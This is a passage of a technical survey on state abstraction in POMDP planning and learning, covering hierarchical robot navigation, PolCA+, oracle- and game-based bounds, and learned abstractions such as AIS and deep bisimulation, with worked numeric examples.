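*Spatial and Temporal Abstractions in POMDPs Applied to Robot Navigation* (Theocharous, Mahadevan and Kaelbling, 2005) uses a tree of places. Its leaves are positions about two metres apart, each paired with a direction the robot may be facing. The level above groups them into corridors and junctions. Each corridor has entry and exit states, and the exit a robot uses determines where it can enter the next junction. The robot updates an exact belief over the leaves and sums it up the tree to the root, so its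 corridor probabilities contain no error from merging states. The hierarchy therefore saves no work in tracking, and its gains have to come from learning the model and planning with it.

A robot is often more certain of its corridor than of its exact position. Mahadevan, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues illustrate this in *Hierarchical Approaches to Concurrency, Multiagency, and Partial Observability* with a run in which uncertainty is lower at the corridor level. They measure uncertainty by normalised entropy, which is 0 when one state is certain and 1 when all states are equally likely. But merging states does not always lower normalised entropy. Theocharous and colleagues give an example with four states whose probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0. Merging neighbours gives two blocks with probability 0.5 each, and normalised entropy rises from 0.5 to 1. They conjecture that merging won't cause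 such a rise when each state leads only to a few neighbours. The machine is a small counterexample. In the first alarm example, where the machine was equally likely to be new or worn, normalised entropy is 0.76 for the four states and almost 1 for the two blocks.

To learn the probabilities, the method starts from an initial model and estimates how often the robot made each transition in the recorded data. It then adjusts the model to match those estimates and repeats both steps. This procedure, called expectation maximisation (EM), improves the fit with each repetition but can settle on a poor solution if it starts from a poor model. The exact version for a hierarchy takes time proportional to the cube of the length of a recording. A shortcut called reuse-training first trains a model of each corridor and junction on its own recordings, then combines these models and trains the whole hierarchy.

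Theocharous and colleagues tested this on data from a known model of a building floor with 465 positions and directions. The table shows how often the most likely state was wrong on 500 test sequences:

| Initial model | Training data | Reuse-training | EM on the hierarchy | EM without a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 738 short sequences, start known | 33% | 37% | 66% |
| Good | 738 short sequences, start known | 33% | 33% | 49% |
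| Uninformative | 246 long sequences, start unknown | 37% | 86% | 88% |
| Good | 246 long sequences, start unknown | 37% | 44% | 49% |

The true model was wrong 18% of the time, and the uninformative model was wrong 89% of the time before training. The models without a hierarchy usually fitted the training data better and the test data worse, which is a sign of overfitting. In the third row, the hierarchy alone barely helped. Reuse-training did much better there, but it had extra information, because its separate recordings came from inside known corridors and junctions.

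On a real robot, training the corridors and junctions separately reduced the error from 65% to 3%. This test was more lenient than those reported in the table. Nobody knew the robot's true position, so Theocharous and colleagues compared the learned model with one they had tuned by hand, and counted a neighbouring position as correct. They used only seven test sequences.

For navigation, they gave the robot multi-step actions such as driving to the end of a corridor. One planner picks the most likely corridor, then the most likely place in it, and acts as if that were certain. Another picks the action with the best average value over the belief, assuming that the state will be visible after the next step. They compared each with a version that used single positions and single steps. In simulation, with the starting position unknown, the results were:

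| Planner | Small building: steps | Reached goal | Large building: steps | Reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely place, no hierarchy | 73 | 100% | 163 | 93% |
| Most likely place, hierarchy | 56 | 100% | 91 | 100% |
| Best average value, no hierarchy | 47 | 67% | not given | 28% |
| Best average value, hierarchy | 47 | 100% | 74 | 85% |

When the robot knew where it started, all four planners took the same number of steps, 29 in the small building and 46 in the large one. The hierarchy therefore helped only when the robot had to find out where it was. It is hard to tell how much the corridor beliefs contributed, because the hierarchical planners also had the longer actions, which help by themselves. A robot that commits to driving down a corridor reaches a junction that may reveal its position, while one that reconsiders at every step may turn left and right indefinitely. In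 the real building, the hierarchical planner took an average of 130 steps from an unknown start and 54 from a known one, but the experiment did not include a planner without a hierarchy.

In a further simulation by Theocharous and colleagues, a robot with a correct map of corridors and junctions still needed good estimates of how it moved and what it sensed. With poor estimates, it reached the goal in only about one run in six, even though it knew its starting position. After the researchers trained the corridors and junctions separately, it succeeded every time.

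### Finding the right blocks

In all of these navigation and surveillance tests, people supplied the hierarchy, usually from a floor plan. Good results therefore show that the inference works for that hierarchy, but not that its blocks and plans are the right ones. The probabilities add up to 1 even when the blocks and plans are wrong, so they cannot be used to detect a mistake.

Theocharous and colleagues did test whether training could repair a partly wrong map. They added false links between corridors and junctions and measured how much of the probability of moving between them the false links held:

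| Starting map | Before training | After EM on the hierarchy | After EM without a hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some false links | 47% | 16% | 42% |
| Many false links | 96% | 61% | 87% |

The hierarchy helped in both cases, but when there were many false links, they still held most of the probability after training. Another test grouped corridors and junctions into three larger sections of the building, and only the links between sections were wrong at the start. Training on long sequences worked about equally well with the hierarchy, which left 13% of the probability on false links, and without it, which left 12%. The initial models in these tests already contained the corridors, the junctions and the positions inside them, so training only had to find the links. Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that their system needs a good initial model.

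Deng, Mehta and colleagues choose the blocks by optimisation. Their algorithm looks for the grouping whose reduced model predicts signals most like the full model does, measured by KL divergence per step. This needs no floor plan, but the monitor may have a purpose other than predicting signals accurately. The machine's two faults produce identical signals, so merging them does not increase the divergence, but the reduced model then can't show which fault the machine has.

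## Experiments with planners that work from coarse to fine

Theocharous and colleagues planned with a hierarchy that people had drawn from a floor plan, and they gave no bound on how much reward the robot might lose by using it. Other planners use an algorithm to choose which states to merge, or compute a bound on the loss and refine the model until the bound is small enough.

### Merging states separately for each subtask

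In *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2003) describe a planner called PolCA and a version for hidden states, PolCA+. They built the planner for Pearl, a robot that reminded residents of a nursing home near Pittsburgh about appointments, guided them to physiotherapy and answered questions. The model has 576 states, which combine the positions of the robot and the person, the battery level, what the person wants and a few other features. The problem would be easy if the state were visible, but Pearl's speech recogniser could confuse a request for the time with a request for medicine, and only one of these requires the robot to move.

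A designer supplies a tree of tasks. Its leaves are the robot's basic actions, and every other node is a subtask that chooses among its children. PolCA works from the bottom of the tree to the top. For each subtask, it

1. copies the rewards and transition probabilities of the basic actions, and models each lower subtask as a single action with the same immediate effect as the action its finished policy would choose,
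2. merges states with the splitting algorithm for bisimulation, considering only the actions available in this subtask, and
3. solves the smaller problem that results.

When the robot acts, it starts at the top of the tree at every time step and goes down until it reaches a basic action, so a higher subtask can interrupt a lower one.

Merging by subtask allows much smaller models, because each subtask has few actions and most features don't affect them. The robot's position, for example, probably doesn't matter to the subtask of giving information. The merging also has to be correct only for the lower policies that PolCA has already chosen. In the machine example, if running a slightly faulty machine earned 0.001 instead of 0, no two states would be bisimilar. But if a lower subtask's policy is to run a working machine and repair a faulty one, a higher subtask that can act only through it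 never runs a faulty machine. Repairing either fault earns nothing and leads to the state "new", so the higher subtask can merge the two faulty states again.

Pineau and Thrun (2002), in *An integrated approach to hierarchy and abstraction for POMDPs*, prove that PolCA's solution is recursively optimal when the state is fully observable. Their proof doesn't cover partial observability. Recursive optimality means that each subtask's policy is the best one given the policies below it. The overall plan may still be worse than the best plan the tree allows, because PolCA fixes the lower policies independently of the higher subtasks.

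For hidden states, PolCA+ also requires each combination of next block and signal to have the same probability from all the states it merges. This is Ledoux and colleagues' condition for an exact coarse filter, so the guarantee is probably lost for another reason. Pineau and colleagues attribute the loss only to the properties of planning with beliefs, but the first step of the method suggests an explanation. The higher subtask's model needs one action for each state, while a policy for hidden states chooses an action for each belief. If the robot knew the state, it would have no reason to ask for clarification during a subtask that answers questions. A model built state by state would therefore leave out the penalty for the clarifying questions that the robot will ask.

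PolCA+ needed 18 minutes to plan for Pearl, while an exact solver completed only two planning steps in 24 hours. Part of the time saved came from using an approximate solver for the top subtask. In simulation, Pineau and colleagues compared PolCA+ with two faster planners. Plain PolCA, which treats the state as visible, took 4 seconds, and QMDP, which assumes that the state will become visible after the next action, took 39 seconds. Both earned less reward than PolCA+. PolCA often answered the wrong question. QMDP repeatedly chose to do nothing, because under its assumption there is no benefit to asking a question.

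Only PolCA+ ran on the real robot. All six test subjects completed the scenario after a five-minute introduction, so the plan was usable, but the test did not measure how much better it was than a simpler one. Pineau and colleagues wrote the model by hand because collecting enough data from elderly users would have been impractical. The simulated rewards therefore come from the same model the planner used.

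### Planning at several resolutions at once

A robot searching a room for several objects needs a belief over positions in three dimensions. *Multi-Resolution POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in 3D* (Zheng, Sung and colleagues, 2020) stores the belief for each object in an octree, which divides space into eight cubes, each cube into eight smaller ones, and so on. Each node holds a number proportional to the probability that the object is in its cube, and a parent's number is the sum of its children's.

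Suppose the space is 4 × 4 × 4 cells and each cell starts with the value 1. A cube of eight cells then has a value of 8 out of a total of 64, or a probability of 0.125. If the camera reports that one of these eight cells is empty, the sensor model multiplies that cell's value by 0.3. The cube's value falls to 7.3 and the total to 63.3, so its probability falls to 0.115. An update changes only the cells in view and the nodes above them. The coarse beliefs are exact sums of the fine belief as long as the objects stay still and the simplified sensor model holds, so merging cells adds no error to the tracking.

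Merging does add error to the planning. At each step, the robot

1. builds a POMDP for each of several resolutions, with larger cubes and longer moves in the coarser ones, and takes the weights within each cube from the current belief,
2. searches all of these models in parallel, estimating the value of each action by simulating possible futures, and
3. carries out the action with the highest estimated value in any of the models.

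The third step compares values from different approximate models, so the chosen action may come from whichever model overestimates most. The coarse models also leave out other objects when predicting a signal, and they use a majority vote over ten sampled cells to determine whether the camera would detect an object in a large cube. Zheng and colleagues give no bound on the resulting loss.

The experiments used simulated spaces from 4 to 32 cells wide, with two, four or six objects and 40 trials for each combination. In the two smaller sizes, a fixed routine that visited every cell and looked in every direction beat the POMDP planners. At 16 and 32 cells, the multi-resolution planner beat this routine in every setting and beat the other planners in most of them. One of those planners had the longer moves but not the coarser states, so this comparison suggests that the coarser states helped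 in addition to the longer moves. That makes it more informative than the earlier navigation tests. In a demonstration, a real robot using the method found three of six objects in about 15 minutes.

### A detailed map nearby and a rough one further away

*PLGRIM* (Kim, Bouman and colleagues, 2021) addresses exploration over distances of more than a kilometre, where even a coarse grid would be too large. It gives the robot two maps. The local map is a dense grid around the robot. For each point, it stores the probability that the point is blocked and the probability that the robot has already covered it, along with the risk and distance of moving to neighbouring points. The global map is a sparse network of places the robot has visited and frontiers where unexplored space begins.

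The global planner first uses QMDP to choose a frontier on the global map, assuming that the robot will know its position after one step and that the map won't change before it arrives. If the frontier is outside the local map, the robot heads towards it. Otherwise, a local planner simulates sequences of moves and observations, and looks for a path that gains a lot of information at little cost and risk. The robot keeps the first part of its previous path as long as that part still looks good on the updated map, so that it doesn't constantly change direction.

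Kim and colleagues compared PLGRIM with two other planners. One chose the best nearby viewpoint, and the other chose a frontier, preferring close ones. The viewpoint planner was competitive in a small simulated subway station but got stuck in larger versions. The frontier planner did well in a simulated cave and badly in a maze with narrow passages. PLGRIM covered more ground than either in the large and complex environments, although the cave and maze figures average only two runs. A four-legged robot also used PLGRIM to explore a lava tube in California.

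Both baselines used PLGRIM's maps, so the comparison tests its planning method rather than the benefit of having two maps. There is no bound on the value loss, and one would be hard to define for this problem because the best exploration route depends on unseen terrain.

### An oracle that reports the region

In *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Zhang and Liu estimate a bound by making the problem easier in a controlled way. They imagine an oracle that knows the true state and tells the agent which region contains it, choosing from a fixed list of overlapping regions. A region of radius k contains every state that the agent can reach from some central state in at most k steps, if each action has its most likely effect. With radius 0, the oracle reveals the state and the problem becomes an MDP. If one region contains every state, the oracle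 adds no information and the problem is the original POMDP.

The planner only has to consider beliefs that fit inside one region, so the problem is much easier to solve when regions are small. The agent has no oracle when it acts, so it tracks an ordinary belief and looks one step ahead. It chooses the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, taking the future value from the solution with the oracle.

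Extra information cannot make the best plan worse, so the optimal value with the oracle is at least the optimal value without it, which is at least what the agent earns. The value loss is therefore at most the difference between the optimal value with the oracle and what the agent earns. Zhang and Liu estimated this difference with 1,000 simulated trials in each of two office buildings, one with 280 states and the other with 200. The robot knew where it started and earned a discounted reward of at most 1 for announcing that it had reached the goal.

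| Building and noise | Radius | Reward without oracle | Reward with oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard | 0 | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.021 |
| A, standard | 1 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.003 |
| B, standard | 0 | 0.866 | 0.883 | 0.017 |
| B, standard | 1 | 0.869 | 0.876 | 0.008 |
| A, noisy | 0 | 0.597 | 0.813 | 0.216 |
| A, noisy | 1 | 0.635 | 0.722 | 0.088 |
| B, noisy | 0 | 0.446 | 0.872 | 0.426 |
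| B, noisy | 1 | 0.565 | 0.818 | 0.253 |

With standard noise, treating the state as visible was nearly optimal. With more noise, the larger regions improved the plan and lowered the estimate of the best achievable reward. The lower estimate had the larger effect in building A, where the radius-0 plan's apparent loss of up to 0.216 falls to 0.126 when the plan is compared with the radius-1 oracle.

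In building B, the robot reached the right area quickly but often couldn't distinguish the goal room from three similar rooms. Small regions are a poor approximation in such a building, because the oracle would usually reveal which of the similar rooms the robot is in, and the robot has to work that out for itself.

The gap is not quite a strict bound, because it is calculated from the reward of a nearly optimal plan with the oracle rather than from the true optimum. By a theorem that Zhang and Liu cite, their stopping rule and a γ of 0.99 allow that reward to fall short of the optimum by up to 0.198, though the real shortfall is probably much smaller. They observed that larger regions narrowed the gap but did not prove that this always happens. Solving time rose from about a second at radius 0 to between 40 and 100 minutes at radius 1, and they could not find a solution at radius 2.

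### An opponent who chooses the state

In *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions*, Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017) look for a guarantee that a robot can cross a grid safely, without hitting a randomly moving vacuum cleaner. The robot always knows its own position, but it sees the cleaner only when the cleaner is close and nothing blocks the view.

The method merges all states that look the same to the robot into a block. The robot chooses an action for the whole block, and an imaginary opponent then chooses which of the block's states the system was in. This produces a game in which both players see the current block, and efficient solvers exist for such games. The opponent could behave like the true random process, so a strategy that succeeds with probability p against the worst opponent succeeds with probability at least p in the POMDP.

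| Grid | Exact POMDP solver | Guaranteed by the game | Same strategy in the POMDP | Best possible if the robot saw everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 0.9882 (176 s) | 0.9740 (0.5 s) | 0.9825 | 0.9882 |
| 5 × 6 | 0.9945 (4,215 s) | 0.9785 (0.5 s) | 0.9893 | 0.9945 |
| 10 × 10 | out of memory | 0.9914 (13 s) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 50 × 50 | timed out | 0.9921 (3,963 s) | out of memory | out of memory |

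The last column gives an upper limit for any strategy, so the loss is at most that limit minus the guaranteed probability. On the 5 × 6 grid, this bound is 0.016 and the true loss is 0.005. On the largest grid, the guarantee still holds, but finding the upper limit requires too much computation.

The guarantee can be much too pessimistic. In a corridor 4 cells wide and 100 long, the game guaranteed a success probability of only 0.834, while the same strategy succeeded with probability 0.998 in the POMDP. In the game, the opponent can move an unseen cleaner anywhere out of sight, so a robot that has just passed the cleaner may meet it again further on. This also affected the strategy in another test, where the robot moved towards the cleaner to keep it in view because an unseen cleaner was more dangerous in the game.

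The method refines the game by restricting the opponent. It adds memory of where the robot last saw the cleaner and rules out positions that the cleaner could not have reached since. It cannot simply split a block, because the robot would then need to distinguish states that look the same. Winterer and colleagues prove that this refinement never lowers the guarantee. In the corridor, remembering which of four regions the cleaner was last in raised the guarantee to 0.973, whatever the corridor's length.

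This kind of memory records what is possible but not how likely it is. Suppose an operator sees only the machine's block, runs the machine in OK and repairs it in FAULT. With γ = 0.9, this policy is worth 9.58 just after a repair. In the game, the opponent always chooses worn in OK, and the guaranteed value is 8.47. If the game also records that the machine has just been repaired, the opponent must choose new for the first run, and the guaranteed value rises to 8.79. More memory doesn't raise it further, because the machine could be worn after one run, so the opponent can choose worn at every later step. An approximate information state uses the same history better because it keeps the probability of wear.

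Counterexample-guided refinement uses a failed check to decide where the model needs more detail. An algorithm checks a property on the abstract model and, if it fails, tests whether the failure can also happen in the full model. If it can't, the algorithm refines the abstraction to remove the failure. For example, the two-block machine can become faulty on the first run after a repair. This can't happen in the full model, so the algorithm would separate new from worn. Winterer and colleagues mention a version for POMDPs, but note that it had no available implementation and no analysis of how it scales.

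### Ignoring signals when they cannot change the decision

A planner can also save work by ignoring some of the signals it will receive. With the machine's two actions and two signals, planning five steps ahead produces 4⁵ = 1,024 branches, but only 2⁵ = 32 if the plan ignores the signals. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, use this simplification to bound the value of each possible first action.

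For the lower bound, the plan ignores signals at selected points in the tree. The agent could always follow such a plan, so the best plan is worth at least as much. For the upper bound, the agent sees the true state at selected points, as it would with Zhang and Liu's radius-0 oracle. If one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, that action is optimal in the full problem. If the bounds overlap, the planner restores the real signals at some of these points and tries again. Kong and Indelman prove that the bounds tighten with these changes and reach the exact values after finitely many of them.

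Suppose the machine's alarm has just sounded, so the probability of a fault is 0.47, and the operator has three steps left with no discounting.

| First action | Lower bound | Exact value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Run | 1.53 | 1.81 | 1.96 |

A repaired machine is certain to work for the next two runs, so the value of repairing is exactly 2. Running first is worth at most 1.96, even if the operator sees the true state afterwards. The planner can therefore prove that the operator should repair without considering any future alarms.

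Larger problems require sampling, which adds error to the bounds. Kong and Indelman's guarantee for their first sampling planner needs very large samples. For four actions, five steps and rewards between −1 and 1, their formula requires about 1.7 million samples at every node to estimate the bounds to within 0.5 with 95% probability. For their second planner, which can stop at any time, they prove only that its estimates become correct in the long run.

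Both planners nonetheless saved a lot of computing time in tests. In a navigation task with noisy beacon signals, the first planner took 21 seconds and achieved a reward of 12.50, while the same method without the simplification took 346 seconds and achieved 12.64, averaged over 100 simulations. In 20 trials, the second planner achieved a reward of 7.53 with 0.05 seconds of computing, while a standard planner achieved 7.46 with 2.5 seconds.

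Kong and Indelman also ask when an agent can commit to its next action before it sees the next signal. To make their bounds hold for every belief the signal could produce, they multiply the lower bound, and divide the upper bound, by the ratio of the smallest to the largest probability that any possible state gives to any signal. After a repair, the machine gives a false alarm with probability 0.1 and stays silent with probability 0.9, so the ratio is 1/9. Even if the two bounds started out equal, they would differ by a factor of 81.

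The remedy is to commit for only some signals and replan after the others. If the operator commits only for silence, the ratio is 1 and the bounds don't loosen. In a tunnel navigation test, the agent safely skipped replanning in 24% of steps and earned 231.3, compared with 235.7 when it always replanned. The agent can compute these bounds during the previous action, so the check need not delay it.

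### Finding the blocks during the search

Two recent planners form their abstract states from the beliefs they reach while searching. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) computes a complete plan in advance, for devices with little time or energy to plan while they run. The plan is a finite-state controller, a set of nodes that each specify an action and, for each signal, the next node. The small counter that solves the tiger problem is an example.

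The algorithm simulates possible futures from the initial belief. When a new action and signal produce a new belief, it looks for an existing node whose belief differs from the new one by at most ξ, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If it finds one, it assigns the new belief to that node. Otherwise, it adds a new node. Once the controller reaches its maximum size, every new belief goes to the closest node, however far away that is.

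You et al. justify merging on the grounds that similar beliefs have similar optimal values. But the errors can accumulate, because each later belief starts from the merged one. For rewards between 0 and 1, the argument for rounded beliefs implies that a controller that is optimal on the merged graph loses at most γξ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, this bound is 9, while no policy can earn more than 10. Keeping the bound below 1 would require ξ = 0.011 and probably far more nodes.

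The algorithm estimates upper and lower bounds on the controller's value by simulation and stops when they are close together. You et al. acknowledge that these bounds guarantee nothing about the optimal value, but argue that the result is close to optimal if the algorithm uses enough samples and merges only very similar beliefs. In their experiments, it produced controllers for problems that earlier offline planners could not handle, with rewards competitive with those of online planners.

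Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *REBA*, are concerned with tasks that never end, such as patrolling several places forever while avoiding hazards. A search that looks only a few steps ahead may choose a move that looks good now but makes it impossible to keep up the patrol. Their planner, the revealed-belief automaton, uses moments when the agent is fairly sure of its state:

1. While searching, it checks whether a belief is concentrated enough, whether the latest signal was informative enough, and whether uncertainty has just fallen.
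2. Beliefs that pass become anchors in a small network, which adapts as new ones arrive.
3. The planner estimates the transitions between anchors, solves the patrol task on this network, and uses the solution to guide the detailed search.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough simulated states, a belief that passes the test probably has a small spread. They measure spread by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which is a kind of volume. This can be small even when the agent's position is very uncertain in one direction. A standard deviation of 10 metres along a corridor and 1 millimetre across it gives the same determinant as 10 centimetres in both directions. The theorem also doesn't give the number of simulated states needed. They also bound the error of the network's guidance, but only under additional conditions. In patrolling and navigation tests, the planner matched or beat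 all the baselines, with gains of 17% to 47% on the main measures.

### Who supplies the hierarchy and what the bounds cover

| Design | Source of the hierarchy | Bound on the loss | Can the planner compute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolCA+ | People supply the tasks, an algorithm merges the states | None | |
| Multi-resolution search | Fixed division of space into eight | None | |
| PLGRIM | People choose the two levels, the robot builds the maps | None | |
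| Region-observable POMDPs | A rule that groups nearby states | Average over starting states | By simulation, after solving the easier problem |
| Game-based abstraction | What the robot can see, plus memory that people choose | Guaranteed safety against an upper limit | Yes, if the fully visible model fits in memory |
| Open-loop simplification | An algorithm chooses which signals to ignore | Value of each first action | Yes, with sampling error |
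| Belief-merging graph search | An algorithm, with a threshold that people set | None relative to the best plan | |
| Revealed-belief automaton | An algorithm selects the anchors | Conditional, for the network's guidance | Partly: it can score each belief |

The bounds that a planner can compute come from solving two easier problems, one too pessimistic and one too optimistic. Unlike the bounds based on ε and δ, they don't require finding the largest error over all histories, but the easier problems still have to be small enough to solve. Bai and colleagues' bound requires solving the full problem. The three designs that their developers ran on real robots have no bound.

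Nearly all of these planners also assume the model is known. Some need only a simulator instead of a table of probabilities, but the simulator still has to be accurate. PLGRIM is a partial exception because it builds its map as it goes, although people choose its rewards and how it measures risk.

A planner can prove that an action is best and still be wrong if its model is wrong. In the three-step example, the planner used a false-alarm probability of 0.1 to prove that the operator should repair the machine. If the true probability is 0.2, the alarm is weaker evidence of a fault, so the chance of a fault is only 0.31, and running the machine is worth 2.07, compared with 2 for repairing it. The planner would still choose to repair, because it computes both bounds from the same wrong model, and those bounds would still not overlap.

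## Experiments with abstractions learned from data

A robot that learns from camera images has to learn both a summary of its history and a model that makes predictions from that summary, using the same recorded runs for both. It has no short list of numbers that an engineer could check, as they could check a false-alarm probability of 0.1 by testing the alarm.

### Training a summary to predict

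Subramanian and colleagues use neural networks for all three parts of an approximate information state (AIS): the summary, the reward model r̂ and the transition model P̂. A recurrent network updates a vector z after every action and observation, and this vector is the summary. Training adjusts the networks to reduce an average over the T steps of each run:

(1/T) Σ_t [ λ (R_t − r̂(z_t, a_t))² + (1 − λ) D_t² ]

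R_t is the reward the agent received, D_t is the distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next summary, and λ is a weight that the engineer chooses.

The agent sees only one next summary at each step, so it cannot calculate D_t. One substitute is the log loss, −log P̂(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t), which is small if the model gave a high probability to the summary that followed. Reducing it reduces an upper bound on the total variation distance. Another substitute, based on maximum mean discrepancy, compares only averages. It works for categories and for outcomes that are nearly certain, but for a continuous outcome it gives the same score to a model that always predicts 0.5 and to one that predicts 0 or 1 with equal probability.

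Neither substitute reveals δ. When a new machine runs, the alarm sounds with probability 0.1, so even a perfect model of the signal has an average log loss of 0.33. If a model of an unfamiliar system has a loss of 0.4, an engineer cannot tell how much of that is error and how much is unavoidable randomness.

The agent learns its policy at the same time as the summary. The summary changes fastest, the action-value estimates more slowly, and the policy slowest, so the policy always uses a summary that has nearly settled.

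The transition model can predict either the next summary or the next observation. Subramanian and colleagues suggest predicting the summary when observations are large, as with images, and predicting the observation when rewards are rare. When rewards are rare, the recorded rewards may all be 0. A network that predicts only its own summary can then make no error by giving every history the same vector and always predicting that vector and a reward of 0. Training the network to predict observations avoids this problem if the observations change, because a constant vector cannot predict them.

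Gelada and colleagues had used a similar pair of losses in 2019 in DeepMDP, a method for problems in which each observation reveals the state. According to *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), an encoder φ turns an observation x into a vector, and training reduces (r̂(φ(x), a) − r)² and −log P̂(φ(x′) | φ(x), a), along with the usual reinforcement learning loss. Training treats φ(x′) in the second term as a fixed target, so the encoder cannot lower the loss directly by moving the target towards the prediction.

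### Learning a belief as well as a model

The vectors in these methods need not represent probabilities, but *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to keep an explicit belief and proves a bound on the resulting error. The method assumes that the true state is available only during training, when a simulator or a laboratory with extra sensors can provide it.

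Their method trains three parts in rotation:

1. A latent model learns to encode each state, together with its observation, as a simpler latent state, and to predict transitions, rewards and observations from it.
2. A belief network takes the old belief, the action and the new observation, and outputs a new belief over latent states. Training moves this output towards the one that Bayes' rule gives in the latent model.
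3. A policy chooses actions from the vector that describes the belief. The policy's own loss does not change the belief network.

The bound covers the histories that the current policy produces. If rewards are at most R*, the average difference between the policy's true value and its value in the latent model is at most

[ L_R + L′_R + R\*L_b + γR\*(L_P + L′_P + L_b + L_O)/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

L_R, L_P and L_O are the latent model's average errors in rewards, transitions and observations. L_b is the average distance between the learned belief and the exact belief of the latent model. L′_R and L′_P measure how much the rewards and transitions of latent states drawn from the belief differ from those of the actual latent state.

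If rewards are between 0 and 1 and every loss is 0.01, the bound is 3.9 at γ = 0.9, where no policy can earn more than 10, and 399 at γ = 0.99, where no policy can earn more than 100. The bound compares the same policy in two models, so it doesn't limit how much worse that policy is than the best one.

Avalos and colleagues train with a different loss from the one in the theorem. The theorem uses the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance between beliefs, but they minimise a KL divergence because it is easier to compute. They also compute it for single updates, each starting from the network's previous belief, while L_b compares beliefs after whole histories. Whether small errors in single updates stay small over a long history depends on properties such as the mixing rate in Boyen and Koller's theorem.

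Avalos and colleagues compared their method with two other agents that learn from histories, running each five times. One was a recurrent network trained only to earn reward, and the other was DVRL, which learns a belief with a particle filter. In a card game that required naming the suit of a card from eight steps earlier, only the new method learned to remember that far back. In a pole-balancing task with hidden velocities, the recurrent network learned faster, but the new method eventually matched it. The new method earned the most reward in a version of Space Invaders that hid the aliens' direction of movement. The results are encouraging for a method with a guarantee, but only the new method had the true states to learn from.

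### Average error and worst-case error

Avalos and colleagues also prove that histories with similar learned beliefs have similar values. Because the theorem covers individual histories, its bound multiplies the average losses by 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two histories. This factor is 2,000 if each history occurs once in a thousand runs, and it is usually much larger because most individual histories are much rarer than that.

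The factor is so large because the AIS theorem uses the largest error on any history, which can be much larger than the average. For example, the average error can be 0.001 when the error is 1 on one history in a thousand and 0 on the rest.

A model error that is rare in the records can become common under a plan made with that model. Suppose the machine's state is visible and the records come from an operator who repaired nearly every faulty machine at once, but ran a faulty machine by mistake in one step out of a thousand. A learned model predicts a reward of 1 for running any machine, faulty or not, and is otherwise exact, so its average error on the records is 0.001. In this model, running the machine forever is worth 10, so the best plan according to the model never repairs it. Under that plan, the model is wrong at every step after the machine breaks down. The plan's true value for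 a new machine is 6.95, compared with 9.58 for the plan that is actually best.

Data collected under the new plan would soon expose this mistake, which is one reason to keep training on data from the current policy. If the model instead underestimates an action's value, the error can last, because the agent avoids the action and never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound that uses averages but takes them over the relevant histories. Let e_R and e_P be the average reward and transition errors over the steps that a policy takes, with later steps discounted. Then

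value loss ≤ Σ [ e_R + ½γV_max e_P ] / (1 − γ)

where the sum covers two policies, the truly best one and the one that is best in the learned model. The best policy never runs a faulty machine, so its average error is 0. The learned model's plan runs a faulty machine in 30% of its discounted steps. The bound is therefore 0.30/0.1, or 3.0, which is close to the true loss of 2.63. Using the recorded error of 0.001 for both policies would have given 0.02.

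Trying out the learned plan gives an estimate of its average error, but the best policy's average error remains unknown.

### Learned distances that collapse or explode

Instead of learning a model and hoping that similar states end up together, one can train an encoder to reproduce a bisimulation distance, which limits how much the values of two states can differ. Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), a method by Zhang and colleagues, does this for images. It trains the distance between two encoded observations to match

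|r₁ − r₂| + γ W(next₁, next₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards under the current policy, and W is the distance between the predicted distributions of the next encodings. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) shows that this training can fail in two opposite ways.

The distances collapse to zero if the current policy earns the same reward in every state, because setting them all to zero then satisfies the formula. For example, an operator who repairs the machine at every step earns nothing in any state, so the distances between all four states are zero. The new and worn states are still 0.338 apart under the distance of Ferns and colleagues, which takes the maximum over actions. An agent whose encoder has collapsed can no longer distinguish the states in which another action would earn more reward. The risk is greatest early in training on a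 task with sparse rewards, before the agent has found any.

The distances can also grow without limit, because their targets depend on the network's own predictions. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the network predicts next encodings that are 20% further apart than the current ones. The second term of the target is then 1.08 times the current distance, so training increases the distance, which in turn increases the next target.

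Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent explosion by shrinking any vector that lies outside a ball whose diameter is the largest distance the true rewards allow. To counter collapse, they reward the agent for reaching situations its model predicts badly. They also train the encoder to preserve enough information to infer which action led from one observation to the next.

The researchers tested these changes on a pole-balancing task that rewarded the agent only when the pole was within 1% of the usual range of angles. DBC did badly. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that does not learn a distance, solved the task but failed when they added irrelevant random numbers to the observations. DBC with limited vectors and exploration rewards solved the task even with the random numbers. In a noisy task of driving a car up a hill, exploration rewards were necessary but not sufficient,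 since plain DBC remained unstable with them. In two larger robot simulations with video backgrounds, the modified method learned somewhat faster than SAC.

A stable distance still gives only a weak guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's value on the merged states is at most

[ 2τ + E_d + 2E_R/(1 − γ) + 2γE_P/(1 − γ) ] / (1 − γ)

if merged states are at most 2τ apart. E_d, E_R and E_P are the largest errors in the learned distance, rewards and transitions over all states. With all four quantities at 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 4.1 out of a possible 10. Training measures none of these maxima.

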